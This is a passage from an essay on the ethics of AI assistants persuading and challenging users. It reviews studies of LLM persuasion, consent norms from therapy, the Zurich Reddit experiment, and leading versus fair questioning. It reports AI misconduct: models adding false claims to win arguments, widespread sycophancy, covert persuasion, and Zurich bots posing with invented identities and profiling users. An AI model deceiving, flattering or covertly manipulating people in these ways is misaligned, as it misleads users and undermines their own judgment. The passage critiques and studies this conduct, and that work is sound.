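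The falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people. When the team told one model to fabricate information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many supporting facts runs out of true ones and adds false ones. Newer models may get more of their facts right, but a developer who rewards persuasion will still be rewarding them for making many claims. Checking claims one at a time also misses whatever a model arguing for an assigned side leaves out, as Anna did with Bob.

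### Models against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

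Much of the advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the team limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims.

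Few people could check 37 claims in a fourteen-minute chat, and participants couldn't sense which were false. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a similar weakness with questions about science, logic and probability. People who saw the right answer after each conversation learned to trust a reliable assistant more than an unreliable one. But people who never saw the answers were persuaded 48% of the time by an assistant that had been consistently wrong, compared with 38% by one that had been consistently right.

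This fits awkwardly with the definition of rational persuasion as giving reasons a person can assess. The user could look up any one of the 37 claims, but not all of them, so they accept the case partly on trust. Their conclusion is less their own than the long list of reasons makes it seem. An assistant could instead give the three or four claims that matter most, say where each comes from, and mention the best evidence on the other side. Judging by the slowed-down model, a shorter case would be somewhat less persuasive, but that model still did as well as a coached champion debater, which is surely persuasive enough.

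The effects also fade. Hackenburg and Wagner's team contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. The models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the team could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

Researchers paid the people in these studies to discuss politics, which most users of an assistant don't set out to do. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that the hard part of persuasion is getting someone's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments.

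*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an eight-week field experiment on 3,160 people under conditions closer to everyday use. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, a design that raises questions about consent. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

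The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, while the open one had a whole conversation about it, so the twentyfold difference in persuasion can't be attributed to openness alone. A more cautious conclusion is that people who don't discuss a policy with a chatbot are fairly safe from its arguments about that policy. That is reassuring about propaganda, but less so about users who bring up politics themselves and want to talk it through.

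A model can also influence such users without instructions to do so. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. About three-quarters of them then talked aloud for about ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o that had not been told to persuade. Compared with a control group, a version that defended "not far enough" moved opinion by about 1 point in that direction, and a version that defended "too far" moved it by about 0.4 points the other way. A version with no assigned position also moved opinion by about 0.4 points, towards "not far enough".

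The team also looked for sycophancy, meaning flattering users or softening or dodging disagreement, and found it in at least 87% of conversations in every version. Sycophancy was associated with users feeling that the model agreed with them and argued persuasively, but not with how far their opinions moved. This is weak evidence that flattery doesn't persuade, because the team had few conversations without sycophancy for comparison. It does suggest that users can feel the model agrees with them even when it has shifted their view.

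*The AI's Poker Face* covers one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. By contrast, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue for a side clearly persuaded people, but those that simply gave information had no detectable effect. A model's unprompted lean may therefore influence people on some topics and not on others.

### Settled facts, open questions and values

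An assistant may volunteer an answer when the question is settled and the answer matters to what the user is doing. To judge whether a question is settled, it is useful to ask whether well-informed people who want opposite policies would still give the same answer. They would agree that vaccines don't contain tracking chips and that the planet is warming, whatever they think of vaccine mandates or carbon taxes. If a parent wants help with a letter refusing a vaccine because they believe it contains a tracking chip, the assistant can say that it doesn't, give its best reason, and answer any objections. It should also look at any evidence the parent brings, since some conspiracies have turned out to be real.

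Other questions are factual, but the evidence doesn't yet settle them. Economists still disagree about how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates, if any. That they disagree is a settled fact, so an assistant can mention it unasked to a user who writes that the research is unanimous. It can also correct a misquoted figure. It should give its own estimate only if the user asks, and then present it as an estimate and say what would change it.

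Some contested questions, such as whether abortion is wrong or whether the state should set wages at all, depend on values as well as facts. An assistant can still correct factual errors about them, but it shouldn't volunteer its own answer. If the user wants arguments, it can offer the strongest ones from several sides. Other moral questions are settled, such as whether slavery is wrong, and an assistant doesn't need to treat them as matters of opinion.

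People mix factual questions with contested ones. Someone might say that immigrants commit most of the crime, so the border should be closed. The assistant can check the claim about crime without taking a position on the border. But it has to check the claims of users who want the border open too, because correcting only one side's errors would be cherry-picking, even if every correction were true. Someone at the company also has to decide which questions count as settled, and people will dispute those decisions.

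An assistant can withhold moral arguments because it is having much the same conversation with millions of other people, which is a better motive than distrusting someone's ability to reason. Galley might object that withholding them is disrespectful, as it was when David withheld the evidence from Rebecca, but Galley's complaint is about people who stay silent out of that distrust.

### The argument from scale

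Spelled out, the argument is as follows:

1. A large part of the public talks to a small number of assistants.
2. On a given contested question, an assistant leans the same way with everyone.
3. Talking to the assistant moves people slightly in that direction.
4. These small movements add up and do not cancel out.
5. It is bad for opinion on a contested question to become more uniform in this way, even if the favoured view is right.

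It would follow that an assistant should not press its own view on contested questions, even with honest arguments that would be fine coming from a friend.

The premise about reach is hard to dispute, since Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of more than 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. The premise about a common lean is only partly true. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) notes that one model may be more right-wing on immigration and more left-wing on reproductive rights, so its influence wouldn't move everyone toward one party. Sycophancy also works against a common lean, because an assistant that agrees with every user leaves them as far apart as they were. Removing sycophancy from a model may therefore strengthen the argument from scale.

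The evidence is weakest on the size of the effect. Eight weeks of deliberate covert argument produced a shift of 1 percentage point, and an accidental lean would presumably do less. Still, 1 point among 100 million users is a million changed answers, and some elections have been decided by far fewer votes. People might also become less certain without becoming more alike. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no sign that AI could raise it.

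Whether small shifts add up depends on what else people read and hear. Friends, newspapers and rival assistants will often push in other directions. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) warns that these influences may weaken because information is becoming easier to get from AI than from elsewhere, and that people may rarely meet a view outside the narrow range that models offer. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) cites some evidence of a similar effect in fiction, from a study in which generative AI made individual writers more creative but their stories more alike. That result may not hold for political opinions, and nobody has yet shown that assistants are making a whole public's politics more uniform.

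Whether uniformity is bad depends on the question. It would be good if everyone believed that vaccines contain no tracking chips, and *Narrowing the Horizon* accepts that models' answers may become more alike simply because they become more accurate. On contested questions, disagreement is useful because people with different views catch each other's mistakes. If most people took their view of abortion or immigration from the same assistant, fewer of them would be able to notice if that view were wrong.

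The argument therefore gives no reason to hold back on settled facts. On contested questions, it supports caution but does not prove harm, since the evidence for two of its premises is weak. Still, caution deprives users of very little, because anyone who wants to hear the arguments can ask for them.

### Silence and false balance

Holding back can influence people too. If a user quotes a false crime figure and the assistant says nothing, the user may take its silence for agreement. If it gives equal space to both sides on whether the planet is warming, the user may conclude that scientists are evenly split. Even a neutral answer can change opinions. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a simulation study, a neutral model had more influence in like-minded groups than in mixed ones, probably because it introduced a perspective the like-minded groups lacked. In Frantzi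 and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o shifted opinion about as much with no assigned position as it did when defending the "too far" position.

An assistant can't avoid influencing what people believe, but it can avoid pushing them by choosing the kind of influence that informed people on both sides would accept as fair. For example, informed supporters of a closed border could accept the correction of a false crime figure, even if they found it unwelcome. They would reasonably object if the assistant then recommended an immigration policy without being asked.

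Suppose a user wants help with a letter opposing a higher minimum wage, and the draft says that every study has found job losses. The assistant can point out that the studies have had mixed results and suggest a sentence about the ones that found losses, which would be accurate and still support the user's argument. If it only fixed the grammar, it would help spread a false claim. Adding a paragraph on the benefits of higher wages would mean arguing with someone who had asked for help with a letter.

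## Whether the user has agreed to be challenged

A user who asks for help with a letter usually hasn't asked for an opinion on the beliefs behind it. Suppose a man tells an assistant that all his colleagues think he is incompetent, and asks it to help him write a resignation letter. If he is wrong about them, he may be about to give up a good job for no reason. If he is right, leaving may be sensible, and he may have other reasons he hasn't mentioned. A cognitive therapist would probably want to spend the session on his belief about his colleagues, but he hasn't agreed to that kind of conversation with the assistant, as a patient has with a therapist.

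### Informed consent in therapy

Informed consent is a person's free agreement to something after learning what it involves. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) give three conditions for it that ethicists widely accept. The person must be able to consent, must do so voluntarily, and must know the relevant facts.

The American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) requires counselors to explain the purposes, goals and techniques of their services, the risks and limits, their own qualifications, and the fees. They must also draw up the plan with the client and review it regularly. The client can refuse any service or change of approach, and the counselor must explain the consequences of refusing.

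Eberle, grosse Holtforth and colleagues (2021), in *Informed consent in psychotherapy*, surveyed 155 psychotherapists in Switzerland, and 92% agreed that consent is an ongoing process. Most also thought it important to discuss treatment goals (93%) and to tell patients about their right to end therapy (86%). Practice may fall short of these attitudes. In earlier surveys that the team cites, only a small proportion of therapists said they discussed risks or alternatives with patients.

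Some therapists, including several British trainees in *Attitudes About Informed Consent*, say that patients can understand therapy only by experiencing it. Critics reply that patients still have a right to know certain facts before they commit. The critics seem right, because a patient can know in advance that the therapist means to question a belief he holds about himself, even if he can't know how it will feel to give it up.

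Two other rules in the code matter for the resignation letter. Counselors must avoid imposing their own values, especially values that clash with the client's goals. A therapist could help the man find out what his colleagues think, but he should be the one to decide whether a secure job is worth more to him than some peace. Counselors who change roles must also get fresh consent and explain that the client can refuse. The code's examples include a counselor who wants to move from evaluating someone to treating them.

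### The objection that an assistant is not a therapist

These rules come from the relationship between therapist and patient, which the man doesn't have with the assistant. A therapist has the patient's agreement, can lose their licence, can consult a supervisor and may have months of conversation to draw on, while the assistant may have only two sentences about the man to go on.

Some people might conclude from this objection that an assistant should leave users' beliefs alone, because it lacks everything that qualifies a therapist to work on them. Others might conclude that consent is irrelevant, because a librarian or a friend will ask "Are you sure?" without getting permission, and nobody thinks they have done anything wrong.

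The case for leaving a user's beliefs alone is strong when it comes to long conversations about them. It is reasonable to let a therapist probe because the therapist has training and knows the patient, so an assistant without these advantages should probe less and ask permission more often. The librarian's question is different because the borrower can dismiss it and still get the book. Ten questions about why the borrower wanted the book would be harder to defend.

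Some of the norms therefore don't apply to an assistant. It doesn't need a treatment plan or a signed form, and it shouldn't look for the underlying belief behind "they all think I'm incompetent" when the user wants a letter. But the user's right to refuse, or to stop after agreeing, still applies because it never depended on the therapist's licence. For the same reason, the assistant should be open about what it is doing and not impose its values.

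The rule about changing roles carries over best to assistants, because they change roles often. Manzini and colleagues describe a young user who is learning to code with an AI tutor and starts telling it about personal troubles. An assistant that goes from drafting the man's letter to examining his beliefs about his colleagues also changes roles, so it should ask first. Manzini and colleagues also suggest that if people come to depend on assistants for essential needs, the moral reasons behind professional norms plausibly apply to the developers too. The objection is therefore weaker for a user who talks to an assistant about work every night.

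Manzini and colleagues point out that people often don't read terms of service, and that on first use nobody can foresee everything an assistant might later do. Both points would weaken a company's claim that users consented by accepting its terms. Manzini and colleagues also warn against overtaxing users with requests for consent. Kenneth Pope and Melba Vasquez express the same worry about therapy in a passage collected in *Informed Consent in Psychotherapy & Counseling*, writing that nothing keeps patients from help as cruelly as a bungled attempt at informed consent. An assistant would be close to unusable if it asked permission before every remark, so it has to infer most consent from what the user writes.

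### Degrees of consent

A user may openly invite a challenge, flatly refuse one, or take a position in between. An assistant can respond to a doubtful belief with more or less force. It can correct the belief in a sentence or two that the user can ignore, ask whether they would like to examine it, or question them about it over several turns, as in Padesky's Socratic dialogue.

| What the user does | Brief correction | Offer to examine the belief | Sustained questioning |
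|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for criticism of the belief | Yes | Unnecessary | Yes, until the user wants to stop |
| Asks a question that invites correction | Yes | Yes | Only if the user accepts the offer |
| Asks for help with a task that rests on the belief | Yes, if the assistant has evidence | Yes, once | Only if the user accepts the offer |
| Mentions the belief in passing | Only if the error is clear and matters | Only if a lot seems to depend on it | Only if the user accepts the offer |
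| Refuses to discuss it | Only to pass on important new information, once | No | No |

If the man had written that he thinks everyone at work finds him incompetent and wants to know where he is going wrong, the assistant could start challenging that belief at once. It could ask what each colleague has said or done, and stay on the subject for as long as he likes. His request covers his beliefs about his colleagues but not his marriage, even if he seems to think the same way about his wife.

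He might instead ask whether his colleagues have stopped copying him into emails because they think he is incompetent. He wants an answer and should get one. That might be the reason, but the project may also have been reorganised. To answer well, the assistant may need to ask a question, such as whether anyone else has been dropped from the emails. Discussing his confidence in general would go beyond what he asked.

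In the original case the user wants a letter, and the assistant should write it in its first reply. Holding the letter back until he talked about his colleagues would use his need for help to pressure him. The assistant can't correct his belief, because it doesn't know what his colleagues think. He is probably exaggerating when he says "all", but pointing that out wouldn't help him. The assistant also shouldn't sympathise as if the belief were a fact, for instance by saying how awful it must be to work with people who think so little of him.

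The assistant can also offer to go over why he thinks this before he sends the letter. The offer is reasonable because his decision seems to depend on the belief and a resignation is hard to take back. If he ignores the offer and asks for a shorter version, he has declined, and the assistant should shorten the letter. The draft needn't mention the colleagues, which protects him whether or not he is right about them.

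If he had mentioned the same belief while asking for help with a spreadsheet, the task wouldn't depend on it. People often grumble about work without wanting to discuss it. The assistant can fix the formula and briefly acknowledge that his situation sounds painful. An offer to talk about it would make more sense if he added that he hadn't slept for a week. Assistants will sometimes misjudge this, and one that treats every complaint as a sign of distress will soon annoy people.

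Finally, he might write that he doesn't want to talk about his colleagues and just needs the letter. The assistant should then drop the subject. It shouldn't work its doubts into the draft, for example by adding a line thanking everyone for their support. But it doesn't have to agree with him. If he asks a week later whether it thinks he was right, he has reopened the subject, and the assistant should answer honestly.

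A rule of consent will tend to miss the people who might gain the most, because those most certain of a false belief are the least likely to ask anyone to challenge it. Therapists have a milder version of this problem, since their patients have at least come to therapy. However, an assistant that has read only two sentences can't tell a rigid false belief from an accurate one, and if it questioned everyone who sounded certain, it would question many people who were right. Offering to challenge a belief at least gives users who are mistaken a chance to agree to it.

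### Useful information nobody asked for

An assistant should also volunteer things a user would want to know, which is often compatible with waiting for consent before challenging them. In many countries people who resign can lose some of their unemployment benefit, and the man would surely want to know that before he sends the letter. Telling him helps with what he came for and leaves the decision to him.

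Evidence about the belief itself is a harder case. Suppose he has pasted in an email thread so the assistant can match his writing style, and two colleagues in the thread thank him for rescuing a project. The emails are some evidence against "all my colleagues", and he may have overlooked them. The assistant should mention them once, in a sentence. If he later found out that it had noticed them and kept quiet, he could fairly complain. It should mention them even if he has refused to discuss his colleagues, since he probably wasn't refusing to hear about something he had missed.

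If the assistant mentions that two people thanked the user, he can read that and move on. It would need his agreement to go further and ask why he discounts their thanks, because a question about how he handles praise calls for an answer and changes what the conversation is about.

### Danger and minors

Professional codes make exceptions for emergencies. One code collected in *Informed Consent in Psychotherapy & Counseling* recognises that counsellors may sometimes have to put the safety of the client or others above the client's wishes. The Canadian Psychological Association lets psychologists go ahead in urgent circumstances with a person's assent, a simpler agreement than full consent, provided they obtain full consent as soon as possible.

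If the man writes that after Friday nobody will have to put up with him again, he may only mean that he will have left the office. The assistant should still ask him directly whether he is thinking of killing himself and tell him how to get help, even if he has said he doesn't want to talk about his feelings. If he writes that he will get revenge on his colleagues before he goes, the assistant can object without being invited to and refuse to help with any such plan. In an emergency, the assistant may bring up more than it otherwise could, but it still may not invent facts or reopen the argument about whether his colleagues respect him. Delusional beliefs need a separate approach.

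The American Counseling Association asks counselors to seek minors' assent, include them in decisions as appropriate, and balance their rights against those of their parents. An assistant often doesn't know a user's age and usually has no parent to consult. A sixteen-year-old who wants to quit a Saturday job because she believes everyone there thinks she is useless should still get her letter, and she should be free to turn down a discussion of that belief. If she accepts, the assistant should keep the questioning short, because she may find it harder than an adult would to disagree with an assistant that sounds so confident. It would do better to ask whether she could talk to an adult she trusts.

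### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes a member's mind, even slightly, the member awards it a mark called a delta. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich replied to 1,061 of these posts with comments written by AI models. The members didn't know they were part of an experiment or that an AI had written the comments.

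*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, describes how the experiment worked. For each post, the models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. Some replies drew only on the post. For others, a model first read up to 100 of the member's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. A third version imitated comments that had won deltas.

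The personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the imitations 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. Reading people's histories, perhaps the most intrusive part of the design, made almost no difference. The researchers left out posts that later disappeared from the forum, so these figures cover 478 of the 1,061. A delta is also a rough measure, since some members may award one for a good argument without changing their minds much.

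Some of the bots also used made-up identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote as a Black man criticising Black Lives Matter, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The outlet's follow-up, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, reproduces the model's profiling instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

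The researchers defended the study in a note to the forum's moderators. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes them as saying they chose "an ethical scenario, where people ask for arguments against views they hold". They wrote that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but thought the subject was important enough to justify it. In their draft, they add that earlier experiments mostly used paid participants who knew researchers were watching, so nobody knew how well AI persuades people in ordinary life.

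The forum's members had given the clearest kind of consent to being challenged, and a bot that simply argued well would have given them much of what they came for. But they had asked for arguments from other people, under rules that kept AI out, and they hadn't invited anyone to work out their ethnicity from old comments. The invented lives are worse, because a survivor's account is a kind of evidence in a discussion of sexual violence against men. Anyone who gave weight to the invented one was relying on something that never happened.

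It is partly true that the study couldn't have worked otherwise, because a label saying "written by AI" would have changed how people responded. In their comparison of models with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by getting informed consent without telling participants whether they would be talking to a person or a machine. But this brings back the artificial setting the Zurich team wanted to escape. The team could at least have asked the moderators, one of whom told Retraction Watch that the moderators are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand.

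Samia Hurst, a bioethicist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), accepts that researchers can sometimes go ahead without consent, provided the risks are no greater than those of daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify it. Researchers should then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. They also need permission from whoever looks after the community. She thinks that a bot posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, though she admits she might not have foreseen this.

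The university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but 404 Media reports that this advice wasn't binding. The lead researcher later received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

### Agreeing to a hidden method

The Zurich team's defence raises the question of whether people can consent to a method that works only if they don't know about it. To some extent they can. Someone can agree to a practice interview without knowing which awkward questions are coming. Participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment on manipulative chatbots, read in the consent form that the researchers wouldn't describe every detail up front. They knew they would be talking to an AI and could stop at any time, and afterwards they learned about the hidden incentive behind the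 conversation. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article, borrowing from the ethicist Sissela Bok, compares this to a public agreeing that its government may keep war plans secret without seeing them.

Doctors face a related problem. Consent requires them to warn patients about side effects, but the warning can do harm by making those effects more likely, which researchers call the nocebo effect. A doctor could ask patients beforehand how much they want to hear about minor side effects, and a patient who chose to hear little would still know what kind of information the doctor was leaving out.

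It is much harder to use a hidden method to give someone a belief worth keeping. Suppose the man puts off his resignation and tells the assistant to use any trick it likes to convince him that his colleagues respect him. He asked for this, so he may have little ground to complain that it wronged him. But if it invents a reassuring study, he is in the same position as the woman comforted with an invented statistic.

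Experimenters can deal with this by telling participants the truth at the end. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), for example, the researchers warned participants that what they read might be inaccurate, and corrected the false claims before anyone left. Unlike those researchers, the man wants the new belief to last, so telling him about the trick afterwards would undo what he asked for, and never telling him would leave him to decide about his job on false evidence. The assistant should decline to use tricks and offer to go through the real evidence with him. Being open about trying to change his mind would probably not make it much less persuasive, since Costello, Pennycook and Rand's arguments still weakened belief in conspiracies among people who knew the AI would try to change their minds.

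## Open questions and leading questions

When a user agrees to go through the evidence for a belief, the assistant will mostly ask questions. Questions can push the user towards an answer, even though they seem gentler than arguing because the user does most of the talking. A question that does this may be harder to resist than an argument because it doesn't openly make a claim the user can disagree with.

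A question seeks information if the asker doesn't know the answer and will make use of it. A leading question steers the person toward an answer the questioner has already chosen. A question's grammar doesn't show which kind it is. "Did you pass your other exams?" allows only a yes or a no, but it seeks information. "Why do you always assume the worst?" can get an answer of any length, but it takes for granted that the user always does. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *Staff Perspective*, a blog for clinicians, complains that many therapists call any use of open questions Socratic, a usage that misses this difference.

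### One belief, two conversations

Suppose a student tells an assistant, "I failed one exam, so I will never be a doctor," and agrees to talk it over.

The assistant might begin, "Don't you think plenty of doctors have failed an exam?" The user supposes they have. "So is it really logical to let one exam decide your whole career?" She says no. "Then what would be a fairer way to see it?" She answers that one exam doesn't matter, and the assistant congratulates her on the insight.

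The student has gone from a gloomy belief to a cheerful one, but the assistant still doesn't know which exam she failed, and her medical school may not let her retake it. The first two questions each had one acceptable answer, which she could guess from the wording. The last was worded as an open question, but by then she had already agreed to every step leading to the conclusion.

The assistant could instead ask which exam it was and what happens now. She says it was first-year biochemistry, which she can resit in August, and that anyone who fails again has to leave the course. The assistant asks what makes her think she'll never be a doctor. She says she revised for six weeks and failed anyway, so she doesn't see why August would be different. The assistant asks how her other exams went, and she says fine, apart from a narrow pass in physiology. It asks what happened to other people who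 failed biochemistry. She knows two, one who passed the resit and one who left. The assistant lists all this in her own words and asks how it fits with "never". She decides that "never" was too strong, that August really could end her chances at this school, and that rereading her notes for six weeks was probably a bad way to revise.

This conclusion is less comforting than "one exam doesn't matter", but more useful. The assistant couldn't have planned it, because it didn't know about the resit or how she had revised. It also asked about her other exams and the other students, even though the answers might have supported her fear, and partly did.

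A series of questions can be leading even if no single question is. An assistant might ask the student what went well this year, who believes in her, and which setbacks she has overcome before. It doesn't know the answers, but it is asking for evidence on only one side, so the result is one-sided, as it was when Anna kept facts from Bob. The student may be less likely to notice what is missing because she supplied the evidence herself.

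Small differences in wording matter too. *SleepPathfinder* (2026) describes a chatbot for people with insomnia that asks several types of Socratic question. One type begins "How did you know…?" and another "Why do you assume…?" Someone who believes that a bad night will ruin the next day can answer the first by giving a reason, but the wording of the second already labels the belief an assumption.

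Padesky also warns therapists against rapid-fire questions. She wants them to stay silent after a big question for as long as the client needs, and not answer it themselves. An assistant can do something similar by asking one question and ending its message there, without suggesting answers.

### Correcting, informing or discovering

Cognitive therapists have never quite agreed on whether their questions should lead clients to a particular answer. Padesky argued in 1993 that questions should help clients discover answers for themselves. Kazantzis and colleagues, including Padesky, took up the question again in a panel discussion published in 2014, and Kazantzis published the results of another expert panel on the subject in 2018.

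Beck's original training manual tells therapists to "use questioning rather than disputation and indoctrination" (quoted in Psychology Tools' *Socratic Method / Socratic Questioning / Socratic Dialogue*). In a 1989 chapter, Beck and Marjorie Weishaar say that the patient decides whether to reject, modify or keep a belief, and that the therapist never intends to "exhort or cajole" the patient into new beliefs (quoted by the Center for Deployment Psychology).

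Other descriptions of the method fix the result in advance, which makes it hard for the questioner to be curious about whether a belief is true. Cognitive processing therapy treats post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) by working on beliefs about the trauma. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy to adapt cognitive processing therapy (CPT MOST)*, a plan for a trial with veterans, has therapists adopt "a stance of respectful curiosity" so that the veterans come to realise that certain beliefs are inaccurate. *A Novel Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Generative AI Tool (Socrates 2.0)*, a plan for testing an AI tool, describes Socratic dialogue as a collaborative way of "identifying and dismantling" unrealistic or unhelpful beliefs.

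The case for correction is strongest with beliefs like one in the Socrates 2.0 plan: "If I had dressed differently, I would not have been assaulted." A therapist with no view on whether the survivor was to blame would be a poor one, and pretending to have no view might leave the survivor thinking the question was open. But the therapist still doesn't know why the survivor blames herself. She may be repeating what a relative told her, or she may find blame easier to bear than the thought that she couldn't have prevented the attack. So even a therapist who is certain that the survivor wasn't to blame still needs to hear her answers.

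Simply informing people can also be justified. In a 1993 passage quoted by the Center for Deployment Psychology, Padesky contrasts questions that capture the excitement of discovery with questions that "imply there is one truth the client is missing", but sometimes the client *is* missing one truth. If the student didn't know that her school allows a resit, she couldn't discover it by reflecting, and someone would have to tell her or show her where to look.

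Padesky's own method also has aims. In 1993 she used her clinical judgment to decide what to listen for, and she now says such judgment can be quite biased. By 2019 she recommended well-tested models of particular problems, which predict the triggers, beliefs, behaviours and physical reactions a client is likely to have. If the client doesn't mention one of these, the therapist asks about it. She also picks wording that makes change easier. She teaches therapists to smile when they ask clients how they would like their lives to be, because she thinks anxiety shuts down creative thinking.

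All of this steers the client towards certain topics and towards hope, but it need not steer them towards a particular answer. A doctor who suspects a heart problem knows to ask whether the pain spreads to the arm, and she can still accept a no. Padesky wants therapists to find out whether a missing feature is really absent or only outside the client's awareness. The danger is that a therapist who always assumes the client is unaware of it can never be proved wrong. An assistant should be even more careful with such models, because it usually has no diagnosis to show which one applies.

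### When the assistant already knows the answer

Socrates claimed to know nothing, and some therapists imitate him. The psychologist James Overholser lists disavowing knowledge as one element of the Socratic method in therapy. *Professing Ignorance*, a second post from the Center for Deployment Psychology, describes a therapist who "professes ignorance of the topic" to start a dialogue, or asks for the patient's help in understanding it. According to the post, showing patients that their thinking is illogical rarely leads to lasting change.

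Often the questioner really doesn't know the answer. A therapist doesn't know what a patient's father was like, and the assistant didn't know how the student had revised. But an assistant knows a great deal about medicine, law and history, and on these subjects it would have to pretend not to know.

One defence of pretending not to know an answer is that teachers often do it. A teacher who asks a class for the capital of Peru isn't deceiving anyone, because the pupils know that she knows. A question also isn't a statement, so strictly speaking it can't be a lie. And if people retain an answer better when they have worked it out, a little pretence may seem acceptable.

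However, the classroom case is honest only because both sides understand what is going on. People usually go to an assistant for answers, so if it replies "What do you think happens to students who fail an exam?", a student may reasonably infer that it doesn't know. If it adds "I'm not sure myself", it has told her something false. She may then trust the conclusion too much, because she thinks they were both unsure and found it together, when the assistant had chosen it beforehand.

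These objections rule out pretending not to know, but they allow an assistant to ask questions whose answers it knows. Anthropic's disclosure test separates the two fairly well. An assistant could comfortably tell a medical student, "I know the diagnosis, but you said you wanted practice, so what would you check first?" It would not be comfortable admitting that it had pretended not to know so that she would lower her guard.

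In many cases the assistant should state the fact. If the student has pasted in her school's handbook and it allows two resits, not one, the assistant should say so and point to the paragraph. Asking her what she thinks the handbook says would quiz her about something she is worried about and delay an answer she can check in ten seconds. A user who asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller should also get a direct answer. An assistant that withholds a plain fact until the user guesses it treats the user a little as David treated the waitress, even if its motives are kinder.

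Questions are better when the user has the facts or when the matter is theirs to judge. Only the student can say how she revised and whether she still wants to be a doctor. The assistant can also state a fact and then ask a question, because the fact may not address the user's reason for a belief. The student may already know about the second resit and expect to fail it too. After telling her about it, the assistant could ask whether it changes anything for her.

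An assistant shouldn't hide a claim in a question. "Have you ever wondered why your school doesn't publish its resit results?" suggests, without any specifics, that the school is hiding something. If the assistant made the accusation openly, the user could ask for the evidence. A fact-checker could also check the accusation, whereas a count of false statements, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues used, could easily miss the question.

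### Tests for a fair question

A fair question has a possible answer that would change what the asker thinks or does next. The assistant's question about whether plenty of doctors had failed an exam was not fair, because if the user had said no, the assistant would only have reminded them that plenty had. Its question about what happens now was fair, since the answer determined the rest of the conversation. The test applies to each question separately, so an assistant can be certain about a belief and still ask fair questions about it. Nothing a parent says is likely to persuade it that vaccines contain tracking chips, and it shouldn't pretend otherwise. But it can ask where the parent heard this, because a video and a frightening experience at a clinic call for different replies.

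The assistant should also look for evidence on both sides, as Padesky's manual recommends for therapists. With the student, this means asking about the narrow pass in physiology as well as the exams that went fine. If the assistant never asks about the narrow pass, she may later remember it by herself and decide that the whole conversation was a pep talk, so the question is worth asking even if it seems unkind to someone who is already worried. On a settled matter, the assistant can ask for the user's evidence without inventing a second side.

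Users should be able to get the assistant's own view by asking for it. If the student asks, "Do you think I can still become a doctor?", the assistant shouldn't reply, "What do *you* think?" It could say that one failed exam doesn't rule it out, that the resit matters a lot, and that it can't predict her result. A therapist might object that the student will then defer to the assistant instead of working out her own answer. That risk is real, since an assistant that was consistently wrong readily persuaded people in Jones and colleagues' experiment. The assistant can reduce the risk by giving its reasons and saying how sure it is. If it refuses to answer, she'll probably try to guess its view from its questions, and then she can't examine its reasons.

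An assistant could pass these tests and still be very unpleasant to talk to. *Socratic Method, the Violence of Questioning and Self-Knowledge in Teaching Philosophy* (2025), which looks at the method in schools and cognitive therapy, warns that Socratic questioning can feel violent to students and provoke their resistance. Such questioning can still help them explore their own experience if the teacher accepts them as they are. An assistant that asks fair questions therefore still needs the user's consent, especially if it asks many of them.

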